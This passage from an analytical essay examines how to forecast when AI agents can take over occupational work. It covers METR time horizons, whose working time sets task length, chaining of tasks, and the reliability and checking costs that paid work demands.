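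Mertens and colleagues left this choice to GPT-5, but their survey covers at most two instances per statement, too few to show how much instances vary in length. A scenario that workers accept as representative may still be much shorter or longer than most instances.

### Long tasks and long lists of short ones

METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts isn't a long task either, because many people, or many copies of an AI, could each search a part. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what they have already tried.

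To apply this rule to a job, we can imagine giving the work to ten people at once. If they would finish in about a tenth of the time without talking to each other, the work is a collection of short tasks. A week of processing insurance claims is an example. A fraud investigation can't be split this way, because a document found in the third week can change what the investigator should have asked in the first. Translating a long manual falls in between, since ten translators could take a chapter each but someone would have to make their terminology consistent.

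Tutoring can be hard to classify as one long task or many short ones. A semester of half-hour calls with one student is many short tasks if any tutor could take the next call after reading a page of notes. It is closer to one long task if the help depends on what the tutor has learned about the student.

The rule also leaves out how many answers the customer needs to be right. An agent that solves each one-hour problem 90% of the time will solve about 900 of the 1,000. That may be fine for a set of practice problems, but if the customer needs every answer to be right, the agent will almost certainly fail, even though the work splits perfectly into one-hour problems.

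The slopes in the MIT survey may not reliably show which occupations have truly long tasks. In the model that Mertens and colleagues propose, AI success falls faster with length where long tasks have more steps that depend on each other. Architecture and engineering fits this model, since later parts of a design depend on earlier ones, and success there fell by about 8 percentage points for a tenfold longer task. But success fell even faster in personal care, where long chains of dependent steps seem less likely.

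### Task length and time share

The forecast date for a task depends on how long one instance takes, such as a single haircut for a barber. The share of working time spent on the task shows how much of the job would change if AI could do it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that METR's horizon concerns only the length of one instance.

The time it takes to do a task once can differ greatly from the average time a worker spends on it per day. Estimates based on O\*NET data suggest that dental hygienists clean deposits from teeth about six times a day and run a community health clinic about once in 1,000 working days. If running a clinic takes 40 hours, it averages 2.4 minutes a day. A forecaster who used 2.4 minutes as the task's length would put the date when AI can do it three years too early on the faster trend and almost six years too early on the slower one.

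Time shares don't depend on where one instance of a task ends, so economists who study them can mostly ignore that question. Suppose a journalist writes for five hours a day and finishes a 40-hour feature every eight days. The time share is the same whether an instance is a day's writing or a whole feature, because the feature takes eight times as long but happens an eighth as often. But the forecast date is three doublings later for the feature, or 11 to 21 months.

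Multiplying a task's frequency by its length works only if both refer to the same unit. A novelist who tells O\*NET's surveyors that they write "Daily" is presumably counting days of writing. If a language model then estimates the time for a whole novel, the product is thousands of hours of writing per day. Mismatches like this may partly explain why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' first estimates added up to more hours than people work.

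### Cutting long work into pieces

A company can split a long task into pieces before giving it to an AI. If it can cut a 40-hour project into ten four-hour pieces and check each one, a four-hour horizon is enough. That brings the forecast date for the project forward by 12 months on the faster trend and 23 on the slower one. But someone has to specify the pieces, check them and fit them together.

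*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how a company would weigh these costs. In the model, work is a fixed sequence of steps, and a worker can do a step by hand or have an AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several consecutive steps as a chain, and the worker then checks only the last output. A data scientist might define a business question, have an AI fetch and analyze the data and draft a report, then check the report and present it.

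If an attempt fails, the worker tries the whole chain again, so the expected human time is

c / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where c is the time to prompt the AI and check the final output once, and each q is the AI's chance of success on one step. A longer chain fails more often but needs fewer checks. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three consecutive steps, which we can call A, B and C:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check once | AI's chance of success | Expected time using AI for this step alone |
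| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, A and B take less time by hand and only C is worth giving to the AI, for a total time of 35.4. Giving the AI all three steps as a chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The company saves time by including B in the chain even though the AI usually fails at it, because stopping for a person to do B would also mean handling A separately. A forecaster who looked at B alone would conclude that AI wasn't ready to take it over.

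The opposite can happen when steps that suit AI are scattered. In another of their examples, two steps are fairly easy for AI and two are hard. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest choice is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 units of time. If the easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24.

These savings depend on the final check catching mistakes from every earlier step without taking any longer. That is optimistic, since a report can look fine even if the AI fetched the wrong data. In the three-step example, the chain would no longer beat the step-by-step arrangement if the final check took more than about 9 units instead of 4. Demirer and colleagues reply that chains can still save time with longer checks, as long as adding a step to the chain takes less time than handling it separately.

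What counts as one task also depends on where a company can divide the work. They describe "natural seams," such as a finished design or a signed-off specification, where one worker can easily explain the work to the next. Elsewhere, the next worker has to reconstruct what the previous one knew. In their example, a lower-paid worker could wipe the board for a professor during a lecture, but interrupting the lecture to bring them in would cost more than it saved. A forecaster may therefore do better to measure the length of the work between seams than that of a single step or the whole project.

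The evidence for chaining is suggestive. Demirer and colleagues labeled O\*NET tasks as done with AI if people used Claude for them, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They also transferred the labels to 13,482 steps that practitioners had already put in order, from 525 groups of business processes. Runs of consecutive AI steps averaged only 1.45 steps in the O\*NET data and 1.16 in the business processes, but the runs in both datasets were longer than in randomly shuffled data.

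In the O\*NET data, AI use on a neighboring task raised the chance of AI use on a similar task by about 11 percentage points, or 4 to 6 points after adjusting for differences between types of occupation or work. AI use two tasks away made little difference after the same adjustments. Business processes used less AI when the steps that suit AI were scattered, but the researchers found no significant effect of scattering in O\*NET occupations. They think this may be because the order of the O\*NET tasks is only a model's guess.

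These are correlations, and the labels don't show whether an AI did two neighboring tasks in one unattended run. The business-process labels also come from matching each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar meaning. Neighboring steps often have similar descriptions, which alone could produce some of the runs. The results fit the model, but they don't show how long companies can make a chain.

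### When the pieces don't add up to the job

Even if AI can do most of the tasks listed for a job, the job may depend on how those tasks fit together. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. In such a job, doing one task very badly ruins the result, however well the worker does the rest. The title refers to the O-ring, the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

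In the model Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one of four equal tasks, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three, so the product of their qualities rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or 2.37. Total output therefore rises even if the machine's work is only 43% as good as the worker's was. Real jobs probably gain less, because spending a third more time on something seldom makes it a third better.

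Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes how much a company gains from automating another, and that companies may have to automate several tasks together. Workers' income can rise when some tasks still need a person. In that case, measures that average AI exposure across tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

Averaging forecast dates causes the same problem. Suppose a job needs four tasks that take 1, 8, 40 and 1,000 hours. The AI horizon would reach the first three by March 2027 at the latest, but wouldn't reach the 1,000-hour task until June 2028 on the faster trend or December 2029 on the slower one. Until then, the job would need a person, perhaps a more productive one, even with three-quarters of its tasks within the horizon.

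Imas argues that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk, because a company saves the whole salary only when it automates every task. Truck drivers may therefore be at greater risk than management consultants, who combine at least seven or eight kinds of work. But the number of tasks in a job depends on how finely the work is divided. O\*NET lists about 18 per occupation on average, and splitting each of them in two would double that number without making any job safer.

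Workers may also need to do one task to be good at another. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models this kind of learning. A lawyer might still read the documents in a case to argue the case well, even if an AI could summarize them. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way adds little to output, but automating the rest adds more because the worker no longer needs the practice.

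Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that their employment will grow 5% through 2034, while employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall 6%. Accountants also apply tax law to particular clients, sign audits and take legal responsibility for them, which makes their tasks harder to separate. The comparison is weak evidence for the argument because both employment figures are projections.

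### Better units

A more useful unit would be a piece of work that one person hands to another, together with the request, the files and a standard for accepting it. The job itself would then determine where the task starts and ends. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark. They built tasks from the representative work of professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and judged the quality of the finished deliverables.

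These deliverables are still fairly short. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median expert time of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks. It also introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations. These tasks have a median estimated time of 4.0 hours and typically come with six reference files instead of one. Both medians are far below the 27-hour horizon, so the sets contain little of the long work whose forecast dates are still in doubt. They also leave out the work of deciding that a deliverable is needed.

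Forecasters could also give each O\*NET statement a range of lengths instead of a single one. Suppose the instances of one statement take a median of eight hours and vary in length as widely as the tasks in the MIT survey. A 27-hour horizon would then cover about 76% of them, and a 160-hour horizon about 96%. The forecast would be a share of instances that rises over time, instead of one date for the whole activity.

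To estimate that spread, researchers need records of many real instances. Some companies' software logs each step workers take in a process, and Demirer and colleagues used eight sets of such logs to check their ordering of tasks. Researchers could also use logs with start and end times to measure how long instances take, but they would have to subtract the days a file sat unopened.

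## Whose working time sets the length of a task

Logs of real work show how long a task takes people who already know the files, the clients and the tools. METR warns that AI horizons are based on the times of people who know none of these. An accountant who has worked with a client for years may close the client's books in two hours, while an equally skilled stranger might need a day. A forecaster who compares the accountant's two hours with AI's horizon will predict too early a date.

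METR calls an outside expert who is new to the work a low-context worker. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, someone who maintains a software package may guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix.

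Occupational task lengths are mostly based on how long experienced workers take. Anthropic asked Claude to imagine a competent professional with the necessary background, and the professionals who created OpenAI's GDPval tasks had an average of 14 years' experience.

### How METR times people

METR's baseliners lack context but are skilled. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR asks them to work as quickly as possible and records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. In 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of general knowledge, such as how to forward a network port. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts in the current task set at about four per task.

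METR set some task lengths in other ways. Its own employees did the tasks that take under a minute, on a web page that started the timer after they had read the general instructions. For the research problems, the length is the eight-hour limit that baseliners had to get the best score they could. They were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the score that agents have to match. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead. In the original set, such estimates drew on trial runs under looser conditions and on the lengths of similar tasks.

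For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues sought out experts for each task and paid them $200–350 an hour, several times what earlier baseliners earned. They formally timed people on only three tasks, all relatively easy to verify, and relied mostly on estimates for the rest. Cost is an obstacle to timing more tasks. At those rates, having four people attempt each of 20 forty-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost $640,000 to $1.1 million.

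### Contractors and maintainers on the same work

Kwa and colleagues directly compared low-context and experienced workers on a few issues (reported bugs and requested changes) from METR's own code. For four of these issues, they had times from both a maintainer and an outside contractor.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plotting step can't find a file or folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min |
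| A statistical procedure doesn't reweight its data | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Half of an issue that contained two requests | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min |
| Ten Python files need simple comments | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

Kwa and colleagues put the gap at 5 to 18 times. The low end is probably too low, because the contractor on the 20-minute issue submitted work that still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractor on the third issue completed a slightly different version of the task.

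AI's results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. None of the three models tested managed to add the comments in 30 attempts, although a maintainer did it in less than five minutes. That failure would be surprising on a five-minute task, but not on a 90-minute one. But contractors and AI struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what DVC, a data-management program, was. The models knew the tools but seemed to have trouble with the larger context of a real codebase.

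If we apply the reported range directly, ten hours of a contractor's work equal 0.6 to 2 hours of a maintainer's, so a 27-hour horizon for contractors equals 1.5 to 5.4 hours for maintainers. By the rule that converts factors into months, this correction delays a forecast by 8 to 15 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or by 16 to 29 months if it doubles every 7. The corrected dates below again use the 50% horizon and start from 27 hours in November 2026.

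| Experienced worker's time | Contractor's time | Date without correction | Corrected date, D = 3.6 months | Corrected date, D = 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 5–18 hours | Already reached | Already reached | Already reached |
| 10 hours | 50–180 hours | Already reached | February–September 2027 | May 2027–June 2028 |
| 40 hours | 200–720 hours | January–March 2027 | October 2027–April 2028 | July 2028–August 2029 |

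The two groups also differ in skill. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured lengths shorter. METR also notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. The correction should therefore be smaller for an occupation whose typical worker knows the job well but isn't especially quick.

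### A multiple or a starting cost

The last two rows of corrected dates depend on contractors being slower by the same multiple on long tasks as on short ones. The times on the four issues fit a fixed delay just as well. The contractor took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on each issue, about 80 on average. If contractors need that extra time only once, to get to know the code, a job that takes a maintainer ten hours would take a contractor about 11 hours and 20 minutes. The correction would then delay the forecast by about three weeks on the faster trend and less than six weeks on the slower one.

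Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues labeled as taking under 15 minutes. The geometric mean of those times is about eight times the 3.9 minutes METR used as the midpoint of the label. On two issues labeled as taking one to four hours, the baseliners took between two and three hours, which is within the estimated range.

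The choice of whose working time to use probably also affected the trend. With the annotators' times, the horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' underestimates for short tasks may explain the difference, because they make weaker models' horizons look too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, whereas the stronger o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified.

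Witkin expects the opposite, that experts' advantage grows with the length of the task. But seven timings are far too few to settle the question, and the comparison is between measured times and estimates. METR's own issues don't settle it either. One of them took a maintainer almost four hours, but METR has no contractor's time for it.

There is also good reason to doubt that the start-up time stays at 80 minutes. Newly hired junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute much, and a stranger who takes over a company's audit has more to learn than one who fixes a single bug. If longer tasks require more background, the start-up time grows with the task and again acts like a multiple of the task's length. For a 40-hour task, the right delay could be anything from a few days to more than a year.

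### How errors in human times affect the trend

METR treats each task's length as if it were known exactly. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for the time horizons widened by 14%.

An error shared by all the human times matters more. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for such an error, which means a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. METR also thinks that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

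Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would bring a forecast forward by one to two months on the faster trend. METR had reason to leave them out, because its pay scheme rewarded baseliners for guessing quickly or giving up so that they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for AI and got about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low. METR had paid the baseliners to spend up to eight hours on a task.

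Since the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, a figure of 3.6 months would stay between about 3.2 and 4. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, a bias that might change the figure more. Suppose a task would take a typical baseliner 20 hours, but METR gives it to a specialist who finishes in ten. An AI that completes it is credited with only a ten-hour task. Only the newest models can do such tasks, so the error shortens their horizons but not those of older models, and progress looks slower than it was.

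The bias is plausible because METR tries to match baseliners with suitable tasks, and the November practice of seeking out highly paid experts could strengthen the bias. If these experts work twice as fast as the earlier baseliners, a horizon of 27 expert hours equals 54 hours on the old scale. The horizon would then have doubled every 3.5 months since March 2025, instead of every 4.2. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to check for this bias.

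### Whether AI can be given the context

An AI agent also starts each of METR's tasks with no prior knowledge of the project. At work, a company could give it the project's documents, records of past decisions, and notes from its own earlier assignments, and it could read them much faster than a new employee. The correction for experienced workers would then shrink. If it fell from twelvefold to threefold over two years while METR's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon in experienced workers' time would double every 2.8 months.

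Kwa and colleagues suggest that AI might eventually acquire context the way employees do. New hires start to become useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job and then do its high-context tasks. Extrapolating the two trends gives a one-month horizon in 2027 or 2028. This assumes that learning a job is much like completing a long, well-specified software task, and METR hasn't tested this assumption.

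In early tests, access to information wasn't enough for models to succeed. The models that failed on METR's own issues could read the code they were supposed to change. In another task, agents had instructions pointing them to a local file that explained how to use an interface, but they typically guessed how it worked and read the file only after getting an error. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Some context also can't be given to models because nobody has written it down.

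More recently, the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated to agents implied a horizon about a twelfth as long as METR's, and a factor of 12 is within the range of 5 to 18. If OpenAI measures tasks by its own researchers' time, the difference in whose time is used could explain the whole gap. But the delegated tasks may also be messier, and Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the result. Naam's finding that the gap widened during 2026 is evidence against companies quickly closing it by supplying more context.

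### Trials with experienced developers

METR has also tested how much AI helps people who already have the context. In its trials, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) compares the first trial, from early 2025, with one that began in August 2025 and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

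| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The slowdown in the first trial makes more sense when tasks are measured in maintainers' time. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, which is 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work if the 5- to 18-fold ratio applies. On METR's own issues, a maintainer also needed an average of 3.5 minutes to review an AI's attempt, so delegating a five-minute fix would have saved little time.

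The second trial probably understates how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have added to the problem.

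*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This gives some support to METR's concern, since the tasks developers held back were the ones where they expected AI to help most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the newer models cause "material acceleration," but METR's fuller account calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

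The new developers' projects were generally smaller and less mature, and their estimated gain from AI was smaller. One might expect the opposite if missing context were the main obstacle, because young projects have less history to learn. But the intervals overlap so much, and so many tasks are missing, that the comparison is little evidence for or against that explanation.

Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of developers choosing what to submit. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a model-training script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour results. But METR chose the task, so the result doesn't show how much the newer model helps people on projects they know well. The pilot also didn't compare either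 model with working without AI.

Kwa (2026) used data on people who do know their projects. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if it is right, a large gain for these researchers doesn't show that the agents could have done the work alone, because the researchers could supply missing context whenever an agent needed it.

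## How reliable an AI must be for paid work

An agent that fails half the time can still save a company money if someone can quickly tell its good work from its bad. If nobody can, one failure in fifty may be too many. Forecasters mostly use the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to measure, but few jobs require exactly 50% reliability.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a task takes a worker L hours. The worker gives it to an agent, spends c hours checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the check catches every failure, the worker can expect to spend

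c + (1 − p) × L

Delegating a task to an AI agent saves time on average when the agent's probability of success, p, is greater than c/L, where c is the time a worker needs to check the result and L is the time the worker would need to do the task. This assumes the worker redoes the task whenever the agent fails. For a four-hour task with a one-hour check, the agent must succeed more than 25% of the time. At 50%, the worker saves an average of one hour per task, and at 80%, about 2.2 hours. The checking time should include the time spent writing instructions, and a company should also add the agent's fee, converted into hours.

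An AI often needs a higher success rate on short tasks, because checking its work takes up a larger share of the time it would save. The maintainers of METR's code needed 3.5 minutes to review an agent's attempt, so to save time on a five-minute fix, the agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October 2026. At that rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if writing the instructions and checking the result take less than 83 minutes in total. The success rates Udinmwen reports imply that reviewing an agent's work could take up to 79% of the normal working time for checks on training runs, but only 25% for complex inference code.

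When nobody checks the work, delegating pays only if the expected damage is less than the labor saved:

(1 − p) × damage < saving

If an agent saves $200 of labor per task and each failure costs $20,000, it must succeed on at least 99% of tasks to break even.

Most checks catch only some failures. To see how much this matters, suppose the four-hour task costs $200 in wages, a check takes an hour, and each missed failure costs $20,000.

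| Failures the check catches | Success rate needed |
| --- | --- |
| No check | 99% |
| 50% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 62% |
| All | 25% |

A check that catches half the failures barely lowers the reliability an AI needs here, and the AI must still be very reliable even if the check catches nine in ten. The quality of the check therefore matters more than its cost. A programmer can run tests on new code, but a manager who reads a leadership program can judge little more than whether it sounds sensible. People may also check less carefully once an agent is usually right.

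### The error rates of human workers

An employer who requires a 99% success rate from an agent may be asking for more reliability than the staff provide. If workers make the same $20,000 mistake on 2% of tasks, the agent can fail on one more task per 100 than they do, so a 97% success rate is enough.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, use human error rates as the standard in this way. In late 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people familiar with an occupation that involves visual tasks, such as inspecting vehicles or identifying animals. They asked how often employees make mistakes on a task, and used the average answer to set the accuracy an AI would need. They also asked how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong, to find out how much of the accuracy came from looking.

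The survey covers 461 tasks but averages only ten answers per task, so the figure for any one task is rough. Respondents may also not know about mistakes that nobody caught. And an error rate depends on what counts as one task. A light truck driver's vehicle inspection involves about 20 visual checks, such as whether there is enough oil. If an AI's mistakes are independent and it gets each check right 99% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 82% of the time. To get the whole inspection right 99% of the time, it would need to get each check right 99.95% of the time.

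Li and colleagues also found that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A company may therefore do best to buy a moderately accurate system and keep people for the cases it can't handle, even when a nearly perfect system is possible. In that case, AI may take over much of the work long before the date it is forecast to reach 99% success.

For office work, comparable error rates are hard to find. Employers often have a quality standard instead, like the one in Hong's tests at Epoch AI, which none of the models met. Mertens and colleagues found in the MIT FutureTech survey that a higher quality standard lowers the success rate, as a longer task does. A claim that an AI is "80% reliable" is therefore hard to interpret until the employer defines success.

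### Horizons at 80%

METR has estimated both the 50% and 80% horizons for many models. The GPT-5 figures are the ones the pseudonymous forum user tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. They come from METR's original task set, while the other figures come from the revised one.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 37 sec | About 6 |
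| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 min | 29 sec | About 8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of more than six, and the 80% horizon by a factor of only two and a half. Some of the difference comes from the change of tasks, which alone raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, and Cotra gives the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. But the gap between the two horizons was also wide for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Ord notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon.

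The curve fitting makes such gaps hard to interpret. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and its 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at any task. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, notes that the 80% horizon has also grown exponentially, but that its acceleration since 2024 is less clear than that of the 50% horizon.

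At an 80% success rate, the MIT survey gives much shorter horizons for general written work than METR gives for software. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the longest tasks that the best models in the survey could do at that rate never took people more than about five minutes. GPT-5, one of the models surveyed, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's tasks. At lower success rates, AI looks better at general written work than at software. In mid-2024, the best models in the survey gave sufficient answers to 60% of tasks that take an hour and a half, while METR's 50% horizon for Claude 3 Opus was four minutes.

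The survey's curve of success against task duration is so flat that a small rise in success greatly lengthens the 80% horizon. If that horizon kept doubling every 2.7 months, it would have grown from five minutes in the third quarter of 2025 to three to four hours by November 2026. METR's 27-hour horizon implies an 80% horizon of about five hours, if the usual fivefold ratio between the two holds. The survey's and METR's 80% horizons would then have nearly converged, although Naam's comparison implies one of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's own research tasks.

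### Above 80%

Estimates of the 99% horizon depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The simplest shape comes from a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Each additional h of length halves the chance of success, as with the half-life of a radioactive material. The 99% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.99), or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

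Ord had proposed this model as a reasonable starting point but withdrew it after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change as the task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard rate, or the risk of failure per minute, is constant. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, so the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones. This makes their 99% horizon shorter than the half-life model predicts.

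METR's logistic curve gives yet another estimate, which depends on the curve's slope. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's original data, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length. On such a curve, the 99% horizon is about 1/18,000 of the 50% horizon. That is probably too pessimistic, because the same slope makes the 80% horizon 19 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas it was only four to six times shorter for most of the individual models METR tested. Fitting one curve to weak and strong models together probably made it flatter than the curves for individual models. For an agent with the typical fivefold ratio, the log-odds would fall by about 2 for each tenfold increase in length.

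Starting from the 27-hour horizon, the four curves imply:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard rate | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 23 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 2 | 5.5 hours | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 84 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 1.08 | 1.4 hours | 15 minutes | 5 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of six and the 99% horizons by a factor of about 260. We can't tell from data near 50% which curve is right. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, yet its 99% horizons were 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain."

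Applying the Weibull curve to people shows how unreliable such extrapolation is. Hamilton estimated k at 0.37 for METR's human baseliners, whose 50% horizon was about an hour and a half. Together, those figures give a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, but skilled professionals are obviously reliable on longer tasks than that. Many of the baseliners failed METR's longer tasks because they gave up or guessed, and a curve fitted to those failures can't show how they do on easy work.

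METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need far more short tasks. About 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths might be enough, but METR's current set has 228 across all lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, so all of them would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero.

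METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. This is weak evidence, since both come from the same fitted curve. If the curve's slope stays roughly constant, they grow at similar rates regardless of how the AI's performance changes where success rates are close to 100%.

### Luck or fixed weaknesses

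A company that needs 99% reliability can run an agent several times and keep a good answer, but only if it can recognize a good answer and the agent's failures are partly due to chance. GPT-5's failures were only partly due to chance. Among tasks near its horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the agent has an even chance of completing each mixed task, it completes half of all tasks on the first try. Two-thirds of its failures are on tasks it can never do, so retrying a failed task succeeds only 17% of the time. If its failures were pure luck, retrying would succeed 50% of the time.

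| Tries per task | Tasks completed if failures are luck | Tasks completed if a third always fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

In the example of the four-hour task with a one-hour check, an attempt is worth checking only if its chance of success is above 25%. The first attempt is above that threshold but the second isn't, so after one failure the worker should usually do the task by hand or change the instructions.

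Nguyen and Fithian allow for this problem in their statistical model by treating repeated runs on the same task as correlated, even after accounting for the task's difficulty and the AI's general ability. They do this because each AI has its own strengths and weaknesses, which could also explain Hamilton's falling hazard rates. If an agent often makes mistakes on some kinds of task and rarely on others, its average success rate will drop quickly at first and then slowly as tasks get longer. The hazard rate will seem to fall even if it is constant within each kind of task.

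An AI that always fails on the same tasks can be better for an employer than one that fails at random, as long as the employer can predict which tasks it will fail. GPT-5's average success rate was 50%, but a company that knew which third of the tasks it always completed could have given it only those and relied on the results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues treat predictability as a part of reliability, along with consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, and how harmful the failures are. They tested 14 models and found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

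Keeping tasks short doesn't guarantee near-perfect success. If an agent fails 2% of tasks of a certain kind however short they are, it has no 99% horizon for that kind of work.

An employer can test an agent's reliability itself, but this is slow for some tasks. A clerk's office that processes 60 similar forms a day can check an agent on 300 forms within a week. A company that writes one market report a week would need almost six years to check that many, and by then the company would have replaced the agent many times. High reliability thresholds may therefore delay the use of AI for the rare, long tasks in O*NET more than for the frequent, short ones, even if the agent is equally good at both.

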